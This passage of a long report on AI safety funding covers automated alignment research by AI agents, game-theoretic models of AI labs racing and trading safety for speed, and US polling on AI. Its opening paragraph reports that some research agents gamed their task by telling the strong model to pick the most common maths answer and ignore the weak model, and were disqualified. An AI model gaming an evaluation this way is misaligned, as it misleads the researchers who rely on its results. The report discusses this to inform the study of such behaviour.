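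Some of the agents also cheated. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the weak model. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions prevented cheating only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours.

The agents' best method partly worked on new subjects, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method worked in maths but made coding results worse. The last test was on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

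Anthropic describes the method it tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a different method, which had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. They suspect they applied it badly, and they tried only one way of getting the model's judgments. The failure on Sonnet 4 is therefore weak evidence against automated research in general. But the experiment hasn't produced a method that improves a commercial model, the result that would matter most to a funder.

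The production test also shows how much outside researchers depend on AI companies. A university group could repeat the small experiment, since it cost about $18,000, the models are openly available, and Anthropic has released the code. But the group would need Anthropic's permission to try the result on Claude Sonnet 4 in the company's training system, however large its grant.

At $22 an hour, the price in this experiment, Coefficient's $140 million would buy more than six million hours of agent work. Whether anyone could use that much depends on how quickly people can check the results. If each result takes a person two hours to check, 100 reviewers working 1,500 hours a year can handle 75,000 results, no matter how many agents produce them. Wen and colleagues expect the main constraint to shift from proposing and running experiments to designing tests that agents can't game. Designing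 those tests takes skilled people, so compute doesn't remove the limit on how much funding the field can absorb, although it should raise that limit considerably for problems with a clear score.

Models also seem to be getting better at less clearly defined work. The Next Web describes an Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices were at least as good as the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. Choosing a next step is easier than deciding which problem to study or whether a finished result is right.

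Anthropic says that problems in alignment research are often harder to define and score than those in capability research. If so, AI agents that work best on well-defined, easily scored problems will tend to speed up capability research more. A donor can choose to pay only for agents that work on safety, but a company that gives equally good agents to all its researchers could see its safety research fall further behind.

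## How competition affects spending on safety

How a company divides its researchers and agents between safety and capabilities depends partly on what its rivals do. In September 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Economic models of AI races help explain how a company could believe this and keep scaling anyway.

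### Why each firm spends too little

Suppose five firms are competing, and a catastrophe would cost each of them $40 billion. If one firm moves $1 billion from capability research to safety, the chance of a catastrophe falls by one percentage point. That saves the firm an expected $0.4 billion, less than it spent, but saves the five firms a combined $2 billion. All five would be better off if each of them did this, yet none has a reason to do it alone. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the industry.

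Competition on speed also discourages spending on safety, because a firm that slows down may lose customers or miss the next breakthrough. Much of what it loses goes to its rivals, so the industry as a whole loses much less than the firm does.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should increase spending on preventing many ordinary accidents, and that this spending is hard to separate from spending on improving the product. But it predicts that companies will neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. Competition could explain the rushed tests, though a company without close rivals can also set itself unreasonable deadlines.

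### A race for one prize

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates its rules. Each firm has a capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is its probability of avoiding disaster. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is

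score = c − s

and the firm with the highest score wins. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a firm minds losing to a rival. A disaster gives everybody 0.

Consider two firms that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The rival therefore holds back only if s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses

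s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

A leader that is 0.2 ahead, facing a rival with complete enmity (e = 1), can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. If the rival would be half as happy with the leader's victory as with its own, the leader can double its safety level.

Races are also much less dangerous when differences in capability are large compared with the speed a firm gives up for safety. If each firm's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, the average risk with two firms is e/μ − e²/3μ², as long as e is no larger than μ. With complete enmity (e = 1), the risk is 67 percent when μ is 1 and about 10 percent when μ is 10.

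People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff. Players took more risks when they fell behind, when their opponent took risks, and when they had taken risks at the start. But each player's risks endangered only that player, so the experiment is a better test of the fear of losing than of whether people would endanger everyone to win.

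### When cheaper safety buys speed

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let firms decide how much compute to buy as well as how to use it. For each firm,

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

where p is performance, s is safety, and X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute that go to each. A and B are the productivity of that compute, while α and β are how strongly safety and performance respond to more of it. The exponent θ is how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its odds of not causing a disaster are s to 1. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every firm loses d.

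Jensen and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, situations in which no firm can do better by changing only its own spending. The table shows what their equations give for two identical firms when α, β, θ and d are all one half and safety compute becomes 3.2 times as productive. In the last column, the firms wrongly believe that this improvement has happened.

| | Before | Real improvement | Imagined improvement |
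|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's spending on performance, % of prize | 4.8 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Each firm's spending on safety, % of prize | 6.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Chance that neither firm causes a disaster | 64% | 81% | 54% |

Cheaper safety makes this race safer, but firms use part of the improvement to go faster. If they had kept their spending the same, the chance of avoiding a disaster would have risen to 86 percent. When firms wrongly believe that safety has become cheaper, they go faster and the race becomes more dangerous than before. Safety benchmarks that mostly measure general capability could cause this mistake.

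Firms may also keep racing even if safety becomes cheaper. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose their speed, and find that both can still end up racing if the only change is faster safety progress.

Cheaper compute can be more harmful than cheaper safety because it also improves performance. If a firm doubles both its performance compute and its safety compute, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at one half and θ at 1.5, odds of 4 to 1 fall to about 3.4 to 1. With θ at 0.5, they rise to about 4.8 to 1. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes a race between identical firms more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β. They acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so it's hard to know which case applies to real companies.

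In their model, subsidizing one AI company can also make the race more dangerous, even if that company is somewhat more safety-conscious than the others. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the company can be careful without falling behind, but a smaller one can increase the risk. When safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping a weaker company catch up is usually a mistake too, since companies take less care when competition is close. Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 and safety donors' early investments in Anthropic could therefore have increased the danger, even if the donors judged the companies correctly. This depends on how much the companies would have raised from other investors, which the model doesn't cover.

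### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

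Once the number of competing firms passes a critical point, each firm expects AGI to leave it worse off but races to build it anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

For example, suppose a catastrophe would cost each of two firms $100 billion and the winner's prize is $20 billion. If one firm races, the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. If both race, the chance is 24 percent and each is equally likely to win. The table shows one firm's expected result, in billions of dollars.

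| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Firm races | −16.4 | −4 |
| Firm holds back | −20 | 0 |

The firm loses less by racing if its rival races, but it should hold back if the rival holds back. Both firms could therefore stop racing safely if each trusted the other to stop, and neither would be tempted to cheat.

With a prize of $30 billion, however, a firm racing alone would expect to gain $4 billion, so it would race even if it were sure that its rival had stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise isn't enough and somebody has to enforce the agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to treating AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. The right policy depends heavily on whether this objection is correct. If firms mainly fear each other, publishing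 and verifying what they do might be enough to slow them down, but if each would race even if the others stopped, only penalties would work.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes players who deploy early no matter how large the shared disaster would be, because waiting only means coming second. That result seems to depend on firms believing that their own entry adds little danger. In the example with a $20 billion prize, a firm facing a $1 trillion loss would hold back even if its rival raced, because joining would raise the risk from 20 to 24 percent.

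In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk reverses when the number of firms passes a critical level. With few firms, extra resources may improve safety because firms can afford more of it. Dziuda suggests combining fewer competitors with more support for those that remain. This could reduce the risk of an accident, but it could also give a few companies a great deal of power, which the model doesn't seem to include.

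*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the incentive to race into discounting (money now is worth more than money later), the danger that labs share, and the contest to be first. A company with no competitors would still prefer to be paid sooner, so ending the contest wouldn't by itself slow companies as much as the public might want.

### Who gives up the compute

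Using the separate model of one regulated company from earlier sections, Gan asks whether extra safety compute should come from capability research or from customers. The table shows what happens if the company starts from the reference case, which Gan calls full speed, and moves ten percentage points of its compute into safety.

| | Full speed | Taken from capability research | Taken from customers |
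|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Safety research | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Customers | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| Immediate pace of capabilities | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Pace of safety learning | 100 | 137 | 137 |
| Months to the most advanced system | 18 | 19.3 | 18 |

If the compute comes from capability research, the safety share triples and capability progress immediately slows by about 11 percent, because its pace is proportional to the square root of research compute and √(40/50) is 0.894. The company reaches the most advanced system only 1.3 months late, since its total compute keeps growing. Safety learning rises by much less than safety compute, because Gan assumes that half of that learning comes from work that needs no dedicated compute, such as studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

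Taking the ten points from customers instead lowers the value of their services by about 12 percent over the 18 months.

Slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. It also keeps each dangerous model in use longer, which adds risk every month. The benefit of extra time outweighs this added risk in Gan's baseline, where taking compute from capability research removes 25 percent more hazard than taking the same amount from customers.

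Taking safety compute from customers can still do less harm than taking it from capability research, because delaying that research hurts customers in two ways. They get better models later, and they wait longer for the chips that the research will free up when it finishes. The safety compute should come from customers if they could use nearly all those chips right away, since the delay would then do more harm. If they couldn't use any of the chips, some of the safety compute should come from capability research. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the research ends.

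That threshold depends on the assumptions. Taking compute from capability research is better, whatever customers could use later, if the company already spends more than 64 percent of its compute on capability research or if the pace depends only weakly on compute. It is also better if the regulator is willing to give up about 30 percent of customer services instead of 11.5 percent, because each further cut hurts customers more.

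Gan thinks Anthropic's accounts support slowing capability research, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 was not for serving paying customers. But that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

These are the main results when the regulator allows an 11.5 percent loss of customer services. In the last two rows, customers can't use the chips that capability research releases.

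| Policy | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% |
| Customers pay, fixed shares | 58% |
| Customers pay, more safety work early | 51% |
| Capability research also pays, fixed shares | 55% |
| Capability research also pays, more safety work early | 50% |

Early safety work helps because it reduces every later risk and because customers have less to lose while models are still relatively weak. Under one simple policy, the company devotes about 26 percent of its compute to safety until it is 30 percent of the way to the most advanced system, then returns to 5 percent. This policy alone lowers the probability to 52 percent.

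The 75 percent risk at full speed is an assumption from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce that risk to 40 percent. If the pause reduced it only to 50 percent, the best policy paid for by customers would leave a 58 percent risk instead of 51 percent. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, the same policy would reduce it to 14 percent. The model is more useful for comparing sources of compute than for predicting a catastrophe.

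Gan also finds that, before setting the shares, a regulator most needs to know whether safety work also advances capabilities, because such spillovers change how much safety work the regulator can require without giving up too much progress on capabilities. Learning how productive safety research is would improve the choice much less.

### What society should be willing to pay

Race models explain why firms spend less on safety than they would jointly choose. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) instead considers how much people should spend if they care only about their own consumption and survival, so his answer doesn't depend on concern for strangers or future generations.

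Three numbers are enough to produce his simplest estimate. Economists commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, about 180 times what an American consumes in a year. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and that 10 percent more safety spending would cut this risk by a thousandth of its size, which is an elasticity of 0.01. Society should keep spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of survival, which gives

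180 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.8 percent

of its income, or about $1,000 per person.

The simplest estimate of the right amount to spend on safety is 1.8 percent of income, and it is proportional to each input. It falls to about 0.2 percent if the risk is 0.1 percent, and rises to about 3.6 percent if safety spending is twice as effective. It rises to about 4 percent if people also value strangers' lives as much as countries' foreign aid budgets imply. Jones's fuller calculations range from 1 to 15 percent of GDP and average around 8 percent.

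In a $30 trillion economy, 1.8 percent would be $540 billion a year. That is about 300 times what philanthropic safety funders expect to give in 2026, and about three quarters of the expected capital expenditure of the four largest technology companies. The elasticity is probably the weakest input. It could be much higher than 0.01 for the next few billion dollars and close to zero after that, because the field has too few people to use the money. So the calculation is a good argument for spending far more than today, but not for spending $540 billion next year.

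It also shows how far a company's incentives are from society's, even without a race. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Anthropic's shareholders can't lose more than the company's $1.5 trillion value, which is less than a two-thousandth of that. (They would presumably also die, but that isn't in the accounts.)

Gan notes that Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Such a tax would also make compute more expensive. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, this makes a race safer when safety gets much harder to achieve as performance improves, and more dangerous when it doesn't.

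### Where public pressure enters

Voters and campaigners can change what firms gain or lose, though not how hard it is to make a model safe. Liability increases d, the loss from a disaster. In the example with two identical firms, doubling d to the full value of the prize raises each firm's safety spending from 6.4 to 8.8 percent of the prize, and the chance of avoiding disaster from 64 to 69 percent. The effect is modest partly because the winner already loses its prize in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms slow down more easily when they bear more of society's losses. But a bankrupt company can't pay, so liability should work better for accidents that cost billions than for catastrophes.

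Customers can punish a careless company before it causes harm. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which an unsafe developer may be found out and lose all its users. If cutting corners raises a firm's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, it is worth doing only if the chance of exposure is below about 29 percent. Anything that makes exposure more likely, such as protection for whistleblowers, would have the same effect as a penalty.

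Earlier work that Jensen and colleagues summarise finds that openness about capabilities also reduces risk, unless the rivalry is intense and a firm can almost guarantee victory by cutting corners on safety. That exception may matter near the end of a race, when firms are close together and the prize seems near.

If a law required companies to use 15 percent of their compute for safety research, a company competing to lead would have a reason to take that compute from customers and keep its capability research at full speed. The law would increase safety research without slowing capability research. A common limit on the pace of capability research stops companies from gaining a lead by neglecting safety, but they could use the compute it frees up to serve customers instead of doing safety research. Combining the two rules would avoid both problems, provided that auditors could tell safety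 work from capability work.

### One firm or all of them

The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman illustrates why it matters how many firms a rule covers. Suppose the leader has capability 1, its rival has 0.8, there is complete enmity between them, and a law sets a minimum safety level of 0.7.

| Who must follow the law | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
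| Nobody | Leader | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Leader only | Rival | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both firms | Leader | 10% | 0.9 | 0 |

If the law covers only the leader, the leader's score drops to 0.3, so the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.5. If the law covers both, the rival can no longer win by lowering its safety level. The leader can then use its whole lead for extra safety and choose a safety level of 0.9, well above the legal minimum.

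The rule for one firm still reduces the danger, because the rival doesn't need to take as many risks when the leader is held back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that a firm's credible commitment to safety can lead its competitors to slow down. This is a fair reply to the claim that restraint by one company is pointless, but it assumes that the rival fears disaster as much as the leader does. If the rival thought there was no danger and took no precautions, holding back the leader would make matters worse.

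The payoffs also show why a leading company might ask for regulation that it won't adopt alone. It would lose everything if only it followed the rule, but gain if its rival had to follow it too. Bueno de Mesquita tells the University of Chicago that companies' calls for common rules need not come from public spirit, because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A smaller company could reasonably suspect the leader of protecting its position, since in this example the rival gets nothing from the common rule. If enmity were lower, with e at one half, the rival would gain too, and its payoff would rise from 0.2 to 0.45.

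The case for common rules is therefore strong when a regulator can reach every serious competitor. If some competitors are abroad, a national law is similar to the rule that covers only the leader, and the outcome depends on how they respond.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single prize. In reality, several companies can sell similar AI systems at a profit, and a company that comes second may catch up the following year. This should weaken the incentive to cut corners on safety, unless the winner could use its system to stay ahead permanently.

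Real companies can also learn during the race, as OpenAI did when it paused after the Hugging Face attack, although nothing suggests that its rivals had agreed to do the same. In the race models by Armstrong and Jensen and their co-authors, firms choose their safety spending once, so an accident can't change how much they spend. A visible but limited accident might therefore slow a race more than either model would predict.

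The models also leave out employees. If safety researchers would resign from a reckless company, it would have a reason to be careful even if it expected never to pay for a disaster. The models assume regulators have unusual powers, such as seeing exactly how a firm uses its compute. A company that could relabel its capability research as safety work would meet a required safety share on paper and race as before.

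The most useful missing number is how much a company changes the share it devotes to safety when a rival gets closer. Anthropic's 6 percent comes from one company in one week, so it can't show whether competition reduced the share. Measuring the share at several companies, before and after a competitor released a much stronger model, would be a far better test.

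## What the public wants and how strongly

Public pressure can change AI companies' incentives only if people want the companies to behave differently and care enough to act on it. Polls from autumn 2026 leave little doubt that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under closer supervision. It's much less clear how many would put that ahead of prices, health care or war. People in Europe or China may think differently.

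### What the autumn polls found

From September 24 to 28, 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the US. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought it was too fast, 8 percent too slow, and a quarter about right. (The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, gives 27 percent for "about right".) Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought AI was moving too fast. The poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points, and it is one of the more trustworthy polls because AP-NORC recruits its panel at random instead of relying on volunteers.

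Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about a slowdown itself in an online poll that ended on September 20. Fifty-five percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The other third weren't sure or didn't answer. Some people evidently think AI is moving too fast but aren't convinced that slowing it down is wise or possible, although differences between the two polls could explain part of the gap between 64 and 55 percent.

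CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, while more wanted to slow it down. Most respondents also thought the US needed to develop AI faster than China.

All three polls took place within two weeks, soon after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But 63 percent of Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly in February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The events of the summer can't have created that majority, though they may have made people more worried or more willing to act.

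### How the question changes the answer

In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered U.S. voters to choose between careful AI development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*. An Axios Harris poll asked Americans whether companies should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 77 percent said yes, as The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports.

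Opinion split far more evenly when CBS News (2025) asked in December 2025 whether the Trump administration was focusing "too much, about the right amount, or not enough" on "promoting AI development", one of several topics in the question.

| What the question was about | Poll | Cautious answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace alone | Pew, February 2026 | 63% too quickly | 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
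| Pace alone | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% too fast | A quarter about right, 8% too slow |
| Slowing down | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 55% good thing | 13% bad thing |
| Safe development or staying ahead of the world | Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 73% safe development | 23% staying ahead |
| Care or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News, December 2025 | 8 in 10 care | 2 in 10 speed |
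| Getting AI right or moving fast | Axios Harris, 2025 | 77% getting it right | 23% moving fast |
| The Trump administration's promotion of AI | CBS News, December 2025 | 45% too much | 43% about right, 12% not enough |

Mentioning China didn't make people in these polls more willing to accept risks. Support for caution was even higher when the alternative was competing with China than on questions about pace alone. But the wording probably helped. Hardly anyone is against developing AI "safely and responsibly", and respondents didn't have to accept that China would actually get ahead. They could well answer differently if told that Chinese companies would have the best models within two years.

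A person can want American AI to develop more slowly and still want the US to stay ahead of China, so the CBS finding about China need not contradict the others. A slowdown in both countries would satisfy both wishes, as would a modest American slowdown if the US had a large enough lead. If neither were possible, people would have to choose, and the AP-NORC poll suggests that more might choose the slowdown. About eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

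Answers to the CBS question about the Trump administration partly reflected people's views of the president, and respondents may also have taken "promoting" AI to mean helping the economy. A politician could cite the 55 percent who thought the administration was doing the right amount or too little as evidence that the public supports current policy.

The answers a poll offers also affect its result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center let people say they were neutral about a new data centre in their area. Forty-nine percent opposed it, 21 percent supported it and 30 percent were neutral. Other polls in 2026 found opposition of 65 to 76 percent. People without strong feelings seem to choose the neutral option when they can, but 70 percent of those who took a side in Annenberg's survey were still opposed.

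Differences between polls are only rough evidence of how wording affects answers, because the polls also differ in their dates and samples. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly splitting one sample in half and giving each half a different version of a question. For example, one half could be told that a slowdown would let China catch up, and the other half that China had agreed to slow down too. The difference between their answers would show how much support for a slowdown depends on an agreement with China.

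### How much AI matters to voters

Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote, buy or protest, as distinct from what they think of it. A policy can have 80 percent support in a poll even if almost nobody would change their vote over it.

Some polls ask about AI in a way that makes it seem more important to voters than it is. In a Quinnipiac poll from early autumn, nearly three quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But the question mentioned nothing else about the candidates, and a voter who likes a candidate's position on AI may dislike their party or their position on abortion. Similarly, 77 percent of registered voters told Fox News in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to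 address AI regulation, according to Balara's *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). They didn't have to say what the government should put off to do so.

AI ranks much lower when people weigh it against other issues. An AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). In a Gallup poll published five days before the election, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). Inflation has been Americans' top issue for four years, and the share who name it reached a new high in October (YouGov, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*, 2026).

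The hardest test of salience is an open question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", because people have to think of AI without seeing it in a list of answers. An issue can do badly on this test and still affect elections, since each person usually gives only one or two answers. But if AI began to appear regularly among the top answers, that would be stronger evidence of salience than any of the ratings above.

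### Reading the exit polls

The November exit polls seem to show that AI had become a major electoral issue. In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. American television networks often share exit poll interviews, so the two results may not be independent.

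Voters rated each factor separately, so they could call several of them major. In the exit poll results published by CBS News (2026), roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living, compared with about 56% for data centres. When voters had to pick their single most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

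People also tend to give reasons for their vote after deciding. Many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, so someone who would have voted Democratic anyway might have heard the argument often enough to call the issue crucial. Even the 23 percent is therefore probably much higher than the share of voters whose choice depended on it.

A survey of 1,000 adults in August avoids part of this problem because it took place before the election. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 48 percent of data centre opponents planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25 percent for the Republican. Much of that gap exists because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres, but the researchers still found a link after controlling for party, ideology and demographics. This makes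 it more plausible that the issue moved some votes, although people who had already turned against Trump could have turned against data centres for the same reason. Separating these explanations would require interviewing the same people several times to see which opinion changed first.

The exit polls also asked about data centres, not the pace of AI research, and someone who likes AI can still object to a data centre nearby. Views on AI and on data centres are related, though. CBS found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good mostly oppose a data centre in their community, while those who think it will help society are more open to one. But when the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, only 13 percent of respondents expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry, while 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent quality of life and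 10 percent utility costs.

### Which worries lie behind the opposition

The reasons for opposition matter because a government could address some of them without affecting AI research. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results of an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which people rated how high various risks were. The remedies in this table are examples of what might address each worry, not policies covered by the polls.

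| Worry | How common it is | A remedy that might address it |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% see a high risk | Better security, limits on who can use the most capable models |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% see a high risk | Retraining, income support, rules on replacing workers |
| People becoming unable to make decisions without AI | 62% see a high risk | Limits on AI in schools and public services |
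| Greater inequality | 54% see a high risk | Taxes and transfers |
| Human extinction | 33% see a high risk | Safety research, tests before release, pacing |
| Data centres' effect on the environment and bills | 28% and 10% mention them unprompted | Planning rules, making developers pay for power and water |

Only some of these remedies would change the balance between safety and capability research. If a government paid generous benefits to everyone who lost a job to AI, the most common economic worry might fade while companies kept developing AI as fast as before. Planning rules could also satisfy many opponents of data centres if they led companies to build elsewhere.

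Worry about jobs may matter more than the table suggests. In the CBS poll from September, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it, while views didn't closely follow age or party. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports a similar pattern in another survey. Three quarters of those who were very worried about losing jobs were pessimistic about AI's future impact, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried at all. Perhaps fear for jobs makes people think badly of AI in general, or perhaps people who already dislike AI expect it to have bad effects of all kinds, including on jobs.

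People are more worried about other people's jobs than about their own. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79 percent expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. But only 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Annenberg asked a broader question, which included having one's hours cut, and found 41 percent of employed people at least somewhat worried. If workers' worry about their own jobs keeps rising, AI will probably become a more important issue to them, since people are more likely to vote or strike over their own pay than over a national forecast.

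Losing control of AI is the worry most closely tied to safety research. A third of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI, including 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans. That is low compared with the other risks in the poll but high for an outcome this severe. CBS also found that most people worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though even more worry about people using AI to harm others.

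Concern about children is harder to measure from these polls. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI in her work, told the Associated Press that children, teenagers and privacy needed protection. Many parents presumably agree, but rules for chatbots that talk to children would not affect most frontier research.

Most of these worries involve distrust of AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78 percent said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage the use of AI to replace human workers, and 78 percent said they were trying to encourage its use to give themselves more power. But 71 percent also said they were encouraging its use for scientific and medical advances, so most people seem to think companies have both good and bad motives. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent worried that the companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. A voluntary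 promise is unlikely to satisfy people with this worry, though they might trust it more if an outside auditor could check it.

### Would people pay for safety research?

There is little direct evidence that the public supports spending on safety research in particular. Most survey questions about AI policy concern rules, speed or priorities rather than money.

The nearest figure comes from a February poll by YouGov (2026), in which 54 percent of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22 percent thought the amount was right and 4 percent thought it was too little. Those who answered "too much" might welcome a shift of money to safety, might want less AI spending of any kind, or might just expect a stock market crash.

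The eight in ten people who want AI kept under human control may not all support safety research. Some could prefer to control AI by banning certain uses, and many have probably never heard that researchers work on the problem. AP-NORC also asked about human control without mentioning any cost. Pollsters would learn more by naming a sum and its source, for example $5 billion a year from a tax on AI companies or from cuts to medical research. Support would presumably be much higher for the tax, given how little people trust the companies, so a government that saw results for only one version could misjudge what voters would accept.

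### Do people have settled views?

A sceptic could say that most people know too little about AI for any of these answers to mean much. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March 2026 how much they felt they knew about AI, 34 percent answered "just some" and 19 percent "hardly anything". The total of 53 percent was about the same as the previous year's 51 percent, even though AI had been in the news constantly. When Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) let 1,087 adults talk freely about how they felt, the largest group, at 33 percent, was "concerned but mixed".

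The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in Gallup's 2023 survey, fell to 31 percent in 2025 and rose to 39 percent in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 30 to 47 percent between 2023 and 2026, even though the national figure barely changed. In 2026, 52 percent of all adults said AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

People who had no views at all would give much more erratic answers than these polls show. Only 9 percent in the 2026 Gallup survey thought AI did more good than harm. In every year Gallup reports, between 73 and 79 percent have expected it to reduce jobs. Sixty-three percent of voters lack faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a view that Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes as largely consistent since 2023. In the same poll, six in ten voters said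 the use of AI was moving too quickly, close to what Pew and AP-NORC found with different samples and slightly different questions.

Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the caution very well either. In a survey from February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) compared how users and non-users of AI answered a question on a scale from "very positive" to "very negative". Among people who don't use AI, 46 percent gave a negative answer and 11 percent a positive one. Heavy users were less negative, but 34 percent still gave a negative answer and only 23 percent a positive one. Experience seems to soften people's doubts about AI without removing them, although people who like AI are also more likely to use it in the first place.

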